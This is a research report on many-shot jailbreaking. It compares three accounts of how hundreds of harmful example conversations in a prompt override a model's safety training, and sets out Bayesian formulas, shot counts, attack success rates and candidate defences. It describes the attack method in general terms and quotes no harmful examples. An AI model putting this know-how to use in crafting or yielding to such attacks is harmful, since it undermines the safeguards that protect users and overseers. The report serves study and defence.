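# Many-shot jailbreaking: revived pretraining behaviour or new learning from the prompt?

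## What many-shot jailbreaking is and what is disputed about it

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting a language model to do what its developer trained it not to do. A user fills the prompt with examples, often hundreds, of an assistant behaving badly, and then adds a request, which the model may answer even if it would have refused without the examples. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what the examples do. Some think they bring back behaviour the model acquired early in training, others think the model learns the behaviour from them as it reads the prompt, and others think they only make the prompt so long that the model's refusals become unreliable.

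### How a model comes to refuse, and how examples change it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers feed it books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) until it predicts well what comes next. The result is called a base model. Predicting text this well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked sum requires arithmetic, and continuing a story requires some representation of what its characters want. The training text contains many kinds of characters, including nurses and swindlers.

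Safety training comes after pretraining. Developers give the model good conversations to imitate, or reward the better answers it produces (reinforcement learning), so that it behaves well and declines harmful requests. A refusal is a short reply saying that the assistant can't help with the request.

Examples in a prompt can change how a trained model behaves without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given ten English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an eleventh English word alone will supply the French. Each example, a question with its answer, is called a shot. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many shots fit. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about as much as a long essay at the start of 2023, and a year or so later some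 held several long novels. Prompts with hundreds of shots became practical only then.

Examples can also steer a model towards good behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, placed at the top of the prompt, turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Many-shot jailbreaking is much the same procedure, but it uses examples of bad behaviour and is applied to a model that has already had safety training.

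*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on the leading models of the time, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. Claude 2.0 still behaved well after a handful of shots, but after hundreds it followed the pattern in the examples. Models from other developers showed the same trend. The effect appeared with harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and innocent questions, which the model answered with insults. Further safety training raised the number of shots an attacker needed but did not eliminate the effect.

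Those models have long been superseded, but the effect persists in some newer ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four newer open models. Three of them (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B) complied more often as the share of harmful examples in the prompt increased. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied, regardless of the mix.

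### Three readings of the same result

The revival reading holds that the examples in a many-shot prompt add nothing to what the model can do and only change which of its existing behaviours comes out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that pretraining text contains enough insult, manipulation and falsehood for the trained model to reproduce them. Safety training then makes such behaviour improbable. Within their mathematical framework, Wolf and colleagues prove that if the behaviour keeps any probability at all, some prompt will elicit it, with more success the longer the prompt. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, give a current version for models that handle images as well as text. They treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of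 a safe mode and a harmful mode. Training suppresses the harmful mode without eliminating it, and each harmful example in the prompt counts as evidence that this mode is the active one.

On the new-learning reading, the model learns the harmful behaviour from the examples in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe the attack as "implicit malicious fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and a developer who fine-tuned a model on harmful answers would expect it to start giving them. Chen and colleagues argue that reading the same answers in a prompt shifts the model's internal computation in approximately the same direction as that training would, although the model's weights do not change and the shift ends with the prompt. On their account, the attack grows stronger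 with length because more shots amount to more training. Their argument does not require the model to have had the behaviour beforehand, so the new-learning reading is more alarming for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by controlling what it learns in pretraining.

The weakened-refusal reading holds that the content of the examples matters less than both of those views assume, or not at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied what filled the prompt and concluded that its length mattered more than its subject, its harmfulness or the number of examples in it. In several of the models they studied, harmless or even meaningless filler also undermined refusals. If they are right, the harmful examples work mostly by making the prompt longer. The attack would then exploit a weakness in how models handle long inputs, and would depend little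 on pretraining or on anything the model learns from the prompt.

The literature separates these positions less neatly than this report does, and authors move between them, sometimes within a page. The clearest case is *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024). They describe revival when they suppress an ability by training and then use examples "to try to bring that capability back", and when they write of suppressed behaviours that "reemerge". Yet they also write that examples allow "re-learning" of what fine-tuning suppressed, and that safety training leaves the "learnability" of harmful behaviour untouched. Anil and colleagues worry about a model "learning harmful behaviors from in-context patterns", but when they discuss the theory of Wolf and colleagues, they describe the prompt as eliciting behaviour the model is already capable of. Even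 Kim and colleagues, who conclude that the attack does not specifically teach harmful patterns, introduce it as one in which the model learns to treat harmful answers as appropriate.

Some of this confusion comes from loose writing, but a good deal comes from the term "in-context learning". The term refers to any change in a model's output that the prompt causes without changing the weights, so it covers both acquiring a new rule and picking out an old one. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) offers a formal guarantee that such learning takes place, and interprets it as "uncovering tasks that were already learned during pretraining", which makes revival a kind of learning. Anthropic's description of many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning is therefore probably correct, but it doesn't settle whether the model is reviving old behaviour or learning something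 new.

Arora and colleagues make the question testable by asking whether later training changes only a model's prior (the probability it gives to a behaviour before it sees any examples) or also what it has learned about the behaviour itself. This is a better question than whether the behaviour was "learned", though they still treat the behaviour as one thing.

### Knowledge, disposition and refusal

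Whether a model gives a harmful answer depends on at least three things, and safety training might remove some of them and leave others in place. The first is knowledge of how to do something. The second is disposition, the tendency to go along with a request or to speak in a particular character, such as a hostile one. The third is refusal, a learned response that blocks the other two.

Suppose a supermarket trains its shopping assistant to refuse all questions about baking. Somebody writes a prompt containing two hundred questions about bread and cakes, each answered in full by a cook who despises the person asking. The prompt ends with a question about lemon tart, which none of the examples mentions. The assistant replies with a sound recipe and a contemptuous remark about the user's pastry.

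The model must have learned the recipe in training, since the prompt doesn't contain it. If the dish had been invented for the prompt and the examples had spelled out the method, the recipe would have come from the prompt instead. The source of the sneer is less clear. Food writing includes many contemptuous chefs, so the examples may simply have selected a character that the model could already play. But if the cook in the examples had been polite about rye and scathing about butter, a habit few writers can have given a character, the model would have had to learn it from the prompt. The missing refusal may have had nothing to do with the cook. Two hundred pages of bus timetables might have had the same effect, and the only way to find out is to test them. One reply could thus combine knowledge revived from training, a manner learned from the prompt, and a failure to refuse caused by the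 prompt's length alone.

The behaviours that Anil and colleagues tested depend on these ingredients to different degrees. To give instructions for something dangerous, a model needs the relevant knowledge and has to overcome its tendency to refuse. Insulting a user takes no special knowledge, and the users' questions in their insult test were innocent, so the model had nothing to refuse. If its refusals had only weakened, it should have answered politely. The insults therefore need another explanation, either a hostile character that was revived or one picked up from the examples, and weakened refusals can explain at most part of what the 2024 work found.

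There is also direct evidence that refusal is a separate component. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They found one pattern that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse, and in some layers the two are nearly independent. One kind of jailbreak lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. In other cases the harm signal was absent while the model processed the request but appeared as it generated the answer. None of the three attacks they analysed was many-shot, and a model can register that something is harmful without knowing how to do it. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a refusal as a sign that the model is unable to do what was asked.

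Dai and Patel test for the same separation using only the model's outputs. They began every answer in their examples with a fixed phrase and checked whether the model copied it. Llama-3.1-8B did so even when it refused. When the phrase was neutral, 87% of its refusals began with it, so the examples were changing the model's behaviour without overcoming the refusal. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the phrase when it refused, but often did when it complied. What the examples teach a model is evidently separate from whether they overcome its refusal, and how the two are related varies between models.

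### What hangs on the dispute

If many-shot jailbreaking revives pretraining behaviour, a model can pass every ordinary test while still having the bad behaviour in a form too weak to notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a similar argument by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) advises, "Do not audit alignment by behavior alone", because a model whose behaviour has been reversed may keep an imprint of the old behaviour that makes it easy to restore. The paper's theory covers fine-tuning on limited data, and it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) addresses the same concern by scoring separately how far a behaviour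 disappears straight after training and how far it returns after further training. The last two papers concern changes to a model's weights, so how much they imply about prompts depends partly on whether Chen and colleagues are right that a prompt acts like fine-tuning.

On the new-learning reading, a clean record in short tests may be good evidence about what the model has stored, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do after two hundred bad examples. On the weakened-refusal reading, tests with short prompts are evidence only about short prompts. Good behaviour in brief conversations should not reassure a developer on any reading, but what a worried developer should check differs. On the revival reading it is what survives from pretraining, on the new-learning reading it is how readily the model picks up new behaviour from a prompt, and on the weakened-refusal reading it is how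 well refusals hold up as the prompt gets longer.

The other issue is whether more safety training could remove the problem. Anthropic reported in 2024 that training a model to refuse prompts resembling the attack "merely delayed the jailbreak". This is easy to explain if the attack revives pretraining behaviour. For Wolf and colleagues, training that weakens a behaviour without removing it cannot make a model safe against hostile prompts, so a developer would have to erase the behaviour completely or keep the material out of pretraining. If the examples teach the behaviour afresh, erasing it would not help, because the next prompt could teach it again. The developer would have to limit what a model learns from prompts, an ability users want. Anil and colleagues warn that if the attack relies on the same machinery as ordinary in-context learning, it may be difficult to block the attack without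 damaging that learning. The weakened-refusal reading is in one respect the most hopeful, since refusals that fail in long prompts might hold after enough training on long prompts. Kim and colleagues themselves put more hope in changing how models process long inputs than in screening what the inputs contain.

A defence that works will not settle whether many-shot jailbreaking revives pretraining behaviour or is new learning from the prompt, because the two accounts have led to nearly the same defence. Chen and colleagues add one example of a refusal to the prompt, reasoning that it acts as a small amount of training in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues add well-behaved examples when a request looks doubtful, reasoning that these count as evidence for the safe mode. Both groups report fewer successful attacks.

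## Theory: what examples in a prompt could be doing, and what each account predicts

The revival and new-learning readings each draw on a theory of in-context learning that predates many-shot jailbreaking. The revival reading draws on the theory that the model uses the prompt as evidence to infer what kind of text it is reading and how such text continues. The new-learning reading draws on the theory that the prompt acts as a brief round of training. The weakened-refusal reading has no comparably detailed theory behind it, but it still makes testable predictions.

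### Examples as evidence

Suppose a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, gives "Polish" as the most probable continuation, although nobody trained it on lists like this one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to ordinary pretraining text. In their theory every document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, that governs which words tend to follow which. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it makes the same inference when it meets a list of examples. Its answer is then an average over all the concepts it knows, each weighted by how probable the prompt has made it:

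p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As the examples accumulate, the weight gathers on one concept, and the model has in effect selected it.

A list of examples, however, doesn't look much like real text. Biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and jumps like this add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps between examples destroy, the model's prediction still converges on the best available one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples also help because they carry more information.

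The proof assumes that the model met the concept behind the prompt in pretraining. To test what happens when that assumption fails, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language with five concepts and trained small models on 1,000 documents in it. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the pretraining data. This is the purest form of the revival reading, but the evidence comes from tiny models trained on very little data, and it does not show where a deployed model's harmful behaviour originates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same kind of account to large models.

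### The two-behaviour formula

For many-shot jailbreaking two concepts are enough, a harmful behaviour and the normal one. The model starts with some prior probability for the harmful behaviour. Each shot has probability P+ if the harmful behaviour is in play and P− if the normal one is, in notation adapted from Arora and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a behaviour after the examples is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of all the examples under it. If the shots are independent once the behaviour is settled, n of them have probability P+ to the power n under the harmful behaviour and P− to the power n under the normal one. Dividing the harmful case by the normal case cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

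**log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × log(P+/P−)**

The odds are the probability of the harmful behaviour divided by that of the normal one. The log odds form a straight line when plotted against the number of shots. The prior sets the line's intercept, and the ratio P+/P− sets its slope.

If P+ = 0.6 and P− = 0.3, each shot doubles the odds of the harmful behaviour. A prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Four shots raise them to 16 to 19 and a fifth to 32 to 19, so the harmful behaviour is more likely than not after 5 shots. If safety training cuts the prior to 0.0001, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the attacker needs 14 shots. Making the behaviour 500 times less probable at the start therefore adds nine shots to the attack.

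If the same training had also lowered P+ to 0.31, each shot would multiply the odds by only 1.033, and the attacker would need about 281 shots. Lowering P+ alone, with the prior still at 0.05, would raise the number needed from 5 to 90. It therefore matters whether safety training changes only the prior, because a developer gains much more by reducing how strongly the examples count than by lowering the prior. If P+ falls to P− or below, no number of shots will be enough.

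### Why a suppressed behaviour can come back

Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version of the same result. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. This step assumes little, since the training text came from many sources, which can always be sorted into two groups. Their main assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable. However much text the ill-behaved component has already produced, its next sentence must differ from what the well-behaved component would write by at least a fixed average amount, β. They measure this difference by the average logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities, so β corresponds to log(P+/P−), but per sentence instead of per shot.

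The proof then constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that component by about e to the power β, until the whole model behaves like it. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the component's. The guaranteed length depends on α only through its logarithm, so training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences. A preset instruction to behave well raises the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a real conversation, the model's polite replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to outweigh them. A many-shot prompt avoids this because the attacker writes the assistant's replies too.

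The theorem has limits that matter here:

- It assumes that α is above zero. It doesn't show that any particular behaviour survives safety training.
- The attacker can't draw sentences from the model's ill-behaved component, and has to make do with a substitute.
- The guarantee covers the next sentence only, and it presupposes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour.
- α describes the model as it stands after all its training. Nothing in the proof requires the ill-behaved component to have come from pretraining.

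The theorem fits well with the view that many-shot jailbreaking revives pretraining behaviour. But the ill-behaved component could be a villain learned from a novel or, just as well, a tendency to imitate whatever a prompt contains.

Wolf and colleagues tested the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, with a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable standing in for the ill-behaved component. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the model misbehave, and their results roughly matched. They also found that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the safety-trained one, and conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good. In the worked example, a fivefold rise in log(P+/P−) would let 3 shots overturn even a prior of 0.0001, compared with the 5 needed before safety training. A fall in P+ would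 have the opposite effect, and the theory alone doesn't determine which happens.

Three sentences are also far fewer than the hundreds of shots that Claude 2.0 withstood in the work of Anil and colleagues. If each shot doubled the odds, a model that withstood 256 shots must have started with a prior of about 10 to the power −77. With a prior of 0.0001, each shot must have raised the odds by less than 4%, which would mean that a well-behaved assistant was almost as likely as a harmful one to give a blatantly harmful answer. Neither number is believable, so the simple formula must be wrong somewhere. The most likely error is the assumption that shots are independent, since the two-hundredth insult adds little evidence to the first hundred. Arora and colleagues allow for this by multiplying n by a fitted coefficient. Their law describes real models about as well as curves with no Bayesian basis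 do, and they don't claim that the models are Bayesian learners.

### The posterior-reweighting framework

Zhang and colleagues start from the same log odds and add three things. First, they separate the mode a model is in from the answer it gives. The chance of a harmful answer is

p(safe) + (p(harmful) − p(safe)) × posterior probability of the harmful mode

where p(safe) and p(harmful) are the chances of a harmful answer in each mode. A model firmly in the harmful mode may still refuse sometimes, so a curve that levels off below 100% doesn't contradict the theory.

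They also let harmless examples count as evidence for the safe mode. If harmless and harmful examples carry equal weight, then adding more examples in the same proportion helps the attacker only when more than half of them are harmful. When fewer than half are harmful, a longer prompt makes the model safer.

The remaining addition is a penalty for redundancy. Two examples on similar topics provide overlapping evidence, so Zhang and colleagues subtract an amount for every such pair, and varied examples therefore have a stronger combined effect. For short prompts, this corrects the assumption that examples are independent, but the penalty can't hold unchanged for long ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so a constant penalty per pair would eventually make the log odds peak and then fall.

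They tested the framework on seven models with up to 12 examples, and harmful answers became more common as they added examples. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 11% with no examples to 29% with four, 36% with eight and 47% with twelve. The rise alone is weak support, because all three readings predict it. The shape of the rise is more informative. If harmful answers tracked the posterior, every four examples would have raised the log odds by the same amount, but the first four raised them more than the next eight combined. Redundancy might explain the slowdown, but so might many other things.

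Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by fitting one to four clusters to its internal activity under different prompts. Two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. That makes a two-mode description reasonable, but the clusters could reflect differences between the prompts, and nothing links either cluster to pretraining. The researchers assume that a harmful mode survives and work out what would follow.

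### Examples as a kind of training

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can produce the effect of such a step by processing a prompt, without changing its weights. They used a simplified, linear form of attention, the part of a model that lets it draw on earlier words. They chose weights for one attention layer so that, given a prompt of number pairs and a new input, its output equals what a simple linear predictor would give for that input after one step of gradient descent on those pairs.

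They then trained small attention-only models on such problems, each with a new random rule. The trained models either arrived at the constructed weights or behaved very much like models with those weights. Because the rules were random, the models could not have memorised the one in the prompt, so this is the clearest theoretical case of learning from a prompt. But every rule was a linear function, the only kind the models had trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

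The step to language models is harder. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applies a similar simplification of attention to GPT models and proposes to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, obtain an exact result without the simplification. Attention passes its output to a further block of the network, whose first layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the final word alone, and c the output for the same word with the prompt in front of it. Changing the weights by

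ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

makes the network treat a exactly as it would have treated c. One can therefore delete the prompt, alter the weights, and get the same output. The computer never performs this alteration. It is a different calculation with the same result.

The identity does not prove that prompts train models, because it holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitably chosen objective, so what matters is what the particular changes do. In tests on linear functions, they found that the implied changes followed a path close to that of real fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

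Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these results show what some set of weights could do, not what the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need some of the weight matrices in LLaMA-7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, and they contain far fewer. Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same examples, and the two changed its outputs differently. One difference was that shuffling the examples changes the result of in-context learning but not that of gradient descent on a whole batch. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

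The order objection is weaker against versions in which the model takes one step per example. It counts equally against the two-behaviour formula, because a sum is the same in any order. Dai and Patel found in their 2026 tests that later examples had more influence than earlier ones, which neither simple theory predicts.

Chen and colleagues apply the training account to many-shot jailbreaking. They take the implied weight change from the work above and approximate its effect on the model's internal response to the final request. The approximation keeps only the first-order term, so it is reliable when the total change is small, which is doubtful for a prompt that reverses a model's behaviour. They also set out to explain why the effect grows with more shots, but their formula divides the summed effect of the examples by the number of examples. The predicted shift is therefore an average,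 which would not grow with more shots unless the effective learning rate grew too.

The training account and the revival account could both be true of the same attack, since the first is about how a prompt changes a model's behaviour and the second is about where that behaviour came from. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new or undo earlier training that had suppressed an existing behaviour, and a prompt that acts like fine-tuning could do either.

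### What each reading predicts

The table uses strict versions of two accounts so that their predictions can be proved wrong. For revival, it assumes that safety training changed only the priors. For weakened refusal, it assumes that only the length of the prompt matters. The new-learning account needs no added assumption.

| Test | Revival | New learning | Weakened refusal | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
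| Curve shape | S-shaped, and straight in log odds; safety training lowers the line but keeps its slope | Gradual rise that flattens as the examples leave less to learn | Rise with the length of the prompt, whatever fills it | All three: harmful answers increase with harmful shots |
| Topic and variety of examples | Varied examples work better, because similar ones repeat the same evidence | Varied examples work better for requests on new topics; matching examples work best for a narrow request | No difference at equal length | Revival and new learning: variety helps |
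| Harmless filler | No effect, or fewer harmful answers | No effect | Same effect as harmful examples of equal length | Revival and new learning: filler does not help the attacker |
| Behaviours absent from pretraining | Never appear | Appear after enough shots | Never appear | Revival and weakened refusal: no number of shots works |
| Spread to unrelated questions | As far as the revived character reaches, possibly to everything | Strongest near the examples, weaker further away | To any request the model would have refused; innocent questions get normal answers | Revival and weakened refusal: harmful requests on distant topics succeed |

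Testing with harmless filler distinguishes weakened refusal from the other accounts, and testing behaviours absent from pretraining distinguishes new learning. No row in the table tests revival alone. The evidence for revival comes mostly from ruling out the other accounts, or from showing that the number of shots needed depends on how common a behaviour was in pretraining.

The curve-shape row is the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because an S-shaped curve and an ordinary learning curve can look alike over the range an experiment covers. Comparing long examples with short ones doesn't help much either, because the theory of Xie and colleagues also predicts that longer examples work better. The experimenter has to keep the length fixed and change the content.

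Some filler, such as a harmless question with a helpful answer, shows an assistant complying, unlike a bus timetable. If many-shot jailbreaking is new learning from the prompt, a model might learn from such examples that the assistant always complies, and would then give more harmful answers without seeing any harmful example. Dai and Patel tested the strongest version of this idea, that only the total number of compliant examples matters, and rejected it for all four of their models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones reduced compliance with harmful requests, even though it made the prompt longer. Zhang and colleagues' counter-evidence would have this effect, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only prompt length matters. In OLMo-3.1-32B the harmless examples had no significant effect, and in GPT-OSS-20B they raised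 compliance very slightly.

### When nothing counts as new

The row on absent behaviours is less decisive than it looks, because "absent" is ambiguous. Suppose an experimenter invents an assistant that is rude about even numbers and polite about odd ones, and a model behaves this way after thirty examples. A defender of revival can reply that pretraining text contains rudeness, courtesy and arithmetic, along with many puzzles and parodies in which the opening lines set a rule and the rest follows it. On this view, the model had already learned in pretraining to work out a rule and continue it, and the examples only selected that behaviour.

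If a model's set of prior behaviours is rich enough, anything it does can be described afterwards as a behaviour to which it had given a small prior. The theory then makes no predictions, because it fits every result. The same problem arises outside jailbreaks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which models imitate a Bayesian predictor and still generalise to classes of function that they did not see in pretraining. The same ambiguity affects experiments on harmless tasks that distinguish task recognition (identifying a task the model knows) from task learning (acquiring a rule it did not have). Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might go beyond the concepts it already has by combining familiar content with a general operation such as copying or reordering. Whether the result counts as old or new is partly a matter of definition.

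On the new-learning side, one can likewise describe even the plainest case of recall as an update to the weights, because Dherin and colleagues' mathematical identity holds for every prompt.

The revival account is easier to test if its priors are stated in advance. If one behaviour is a million times rarer in pretraining than another, and each shot doubles the odds, eliciting the rarer one should take about 20 more shots. An experiment could contradict that prediction, but the difference is small, so behaviours that are merely rare make a poor test. A more useful experiment would compare a behaviour that appeared in pretraining with one that did not, with the same general abilities in both cases.

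### The experiment that would separate the readings

The cleanest design uses four models that differ only in their pretraining data and safety training. Two are pretrained on text that includes the behaviour, and two on otherwise matching text without it. One model from each pair then receives safety training against the behaviour. The experimenter gives all four the same examples and records how many each model needs before it shows the behaviour in more than half its answers. The experimenter also gives them prompts filled to the same length with harmless text, to test whether a long prompt weakens refusal even without the examples.

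| Model | Revival | New learning | Weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in pretraining, no safety training | Few shots (5 in the worked example) | Some number of shots | None, since there is no refusal to weaken |
| Behaviour in pretraining, then safety training | More shots (14 if only the prior fell) | Probably more, to undo the safety training | Enough text of any kind |
| Behaviour absent, no safety training | No number is enough | Some number of shots | No number is enough |
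| Behaviour absent, then safety training | No number is enough | Probably more, as above | Refusals fail, but the behaviour does not appear |

A mixed result is quite possible. If models pretrained without the behaviour showed it after 200 shots, and models pretrained with it showed it after 20, then the examples could teach the behaviour, but most of the attack's strength against an ordinary model would come from pretraining.

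The choice of behaviour could decide the outcome in advance. If the behaviour depends on facts that the examples don't supply, like the recipe in the supermarket example, the test is bound to favour revival. A fairer test would use a manner or rule that the examples show in full. It could be invented and harmless, like the rudeness about even numbers, so that the experimenter can put it in one body of pretraining text and be confident that it is missing from the other. A third body of text could contain the parts (rude replies, remarks about numbers) but never the combination, to address the objection that the model assembled the behaviour from familiar parts.

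Safety training can also spoil the comparison. Some methods train a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid, and the answers to avoid would introduce the behaviour to a model that was supposed never to have seen it. The experimenter would have to use only refusals in safety training, both for the models whose pretraining included the behaviour and for those whose pretraining did not.

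## Experiments on harmless tasks: recognising a known task and learning a new one

If models cannot learn from a prompt anything that pretraining did not give them, the new-learning reading is wrong. Researchers have mostly looked for such learning in small, harmless classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. In these tasks, an experimenter can change the answers in the examples and predict how a model will answer if it is learning from them and how it will answer if it is not.

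### One film review, four kinds of label

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen short film reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with an unlabelled review, "I'd gladly sit through it again." The sixteen include "A joy from start to finish" and "Two hours I'll never get back". A model could label the last review by task recognition, which means working out from the examples that the task is to judge reviews and then judging as it learned to in pretraining. Or it could use task learning, which means learning the rule from the examples themselves. The table shows what each ability would produce on its own under four kinds of label.

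| Labels | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I'll never get back" | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | positive | a guess |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Abstract | 7 | 3 | a guess | 7 |

With normal labels, both abilities lead to the same answer, so a good score doesn't show which one the model used. Random labels leave no rule to learn, so any accuracy above chance must come from recognition. With abstract labels, the model may recognise that it is judging reviews, but it can learn that 7 stands for praise only from the examples. With flipped labels, the two abilities lead to opposite answers, so a model that scores below 50% by the ordinary meaning of the words is following the examples.

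### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested random labels on 26 datasets with six models. The largest was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, or weights. With sixteen examples in the prompt, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source had a larger effect, usually lowering scores by 3 to 16 points. When the researchers kept the texts but removed the labels, the models did about as well as with no examples. The models evidently needed relevant text and the layout, but could mostly do without correct labels. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt.

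Random labels can't support quite that strong a conclusion, because in a two-way task about half of them are correct. If we apply the two-behaviour formula to the normal and flipped rules, each correct label is evidence for the normal rule and each wrong label is evidence for the flipped one. Over a whole prompt this evidence roughly cancels, so the model's prior determines which rule it follows. Even a model that was perfectly able to learn the flipped rule would therefore stick with the normal one here.

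Better evidence for recognition comes from prompts in which Min and colleagues made every label wrong. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification on these prompts but still did better than with no examples.

### Abstract labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared normal, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using up to 32 examples per prompt. The abstract labels were digits, letters or symbols, which they reassigned for every prompt because even a digit can carry a meaning from pretraining (0 leans towards "negative").

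Task recognition barely improved with larger models or longer prompts. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. Task learning depended heavily on model size and prompt length. When the examples had abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from seeing more of them, while large models kept improving. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with real ones. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

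Many-shot jailbreaking also grows stronger over hundreds of examples, and Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks improves along the same kind of curve, a power law. Such prolonged improvement is compatible with both task learning and task recognition. Recognition may level off after a handful of shots on a sentiment task because nothing in the models that Pan and colleagues tested worked against it. Safety training does work against a harmful behaviour, so recognition could need many more examples to reach its full effect in a jailbreak.

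The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, ran the random-label and abstract-label tests on copies of open models saved at successive stages of pretraining. They counted a stage as competitive when one score rose and the other fell, each by more than a point. Every model they examined had competitive stages, and in some models these were more than half of all stages. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.591.

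This evidence is suggestive at best, because two scores that fluctuate randomly will move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation is based on at most eleven models. If the finding holds up, a model that learns new rules easily is not necessarily as good at recognising ones it already knows. Which models are most vulnerable to the attack would then depend on whether it works by reviving pretraining behaviour or through new learning from the prompt.

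### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are closer to a jailbreak, because the examples have to overcome a habit the model acquired in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and flipped a growing share of the labels. Averaged over several two-way tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with all labels correct and 22.5% with all labels flipped, so in the flipped case it was mostly following the examples against the ordinary meaning of the words. Small models barely changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing.

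The same GPT-3 model handled arbitrary labels well in the tests by Pan and colleagues. It could learn a new name for praise, but 32 examples were not enough to make it reliably call praise "negative". A model's ability to learn a new rule from a prompt evidently depends on how strong an existing association the rule has to displace.

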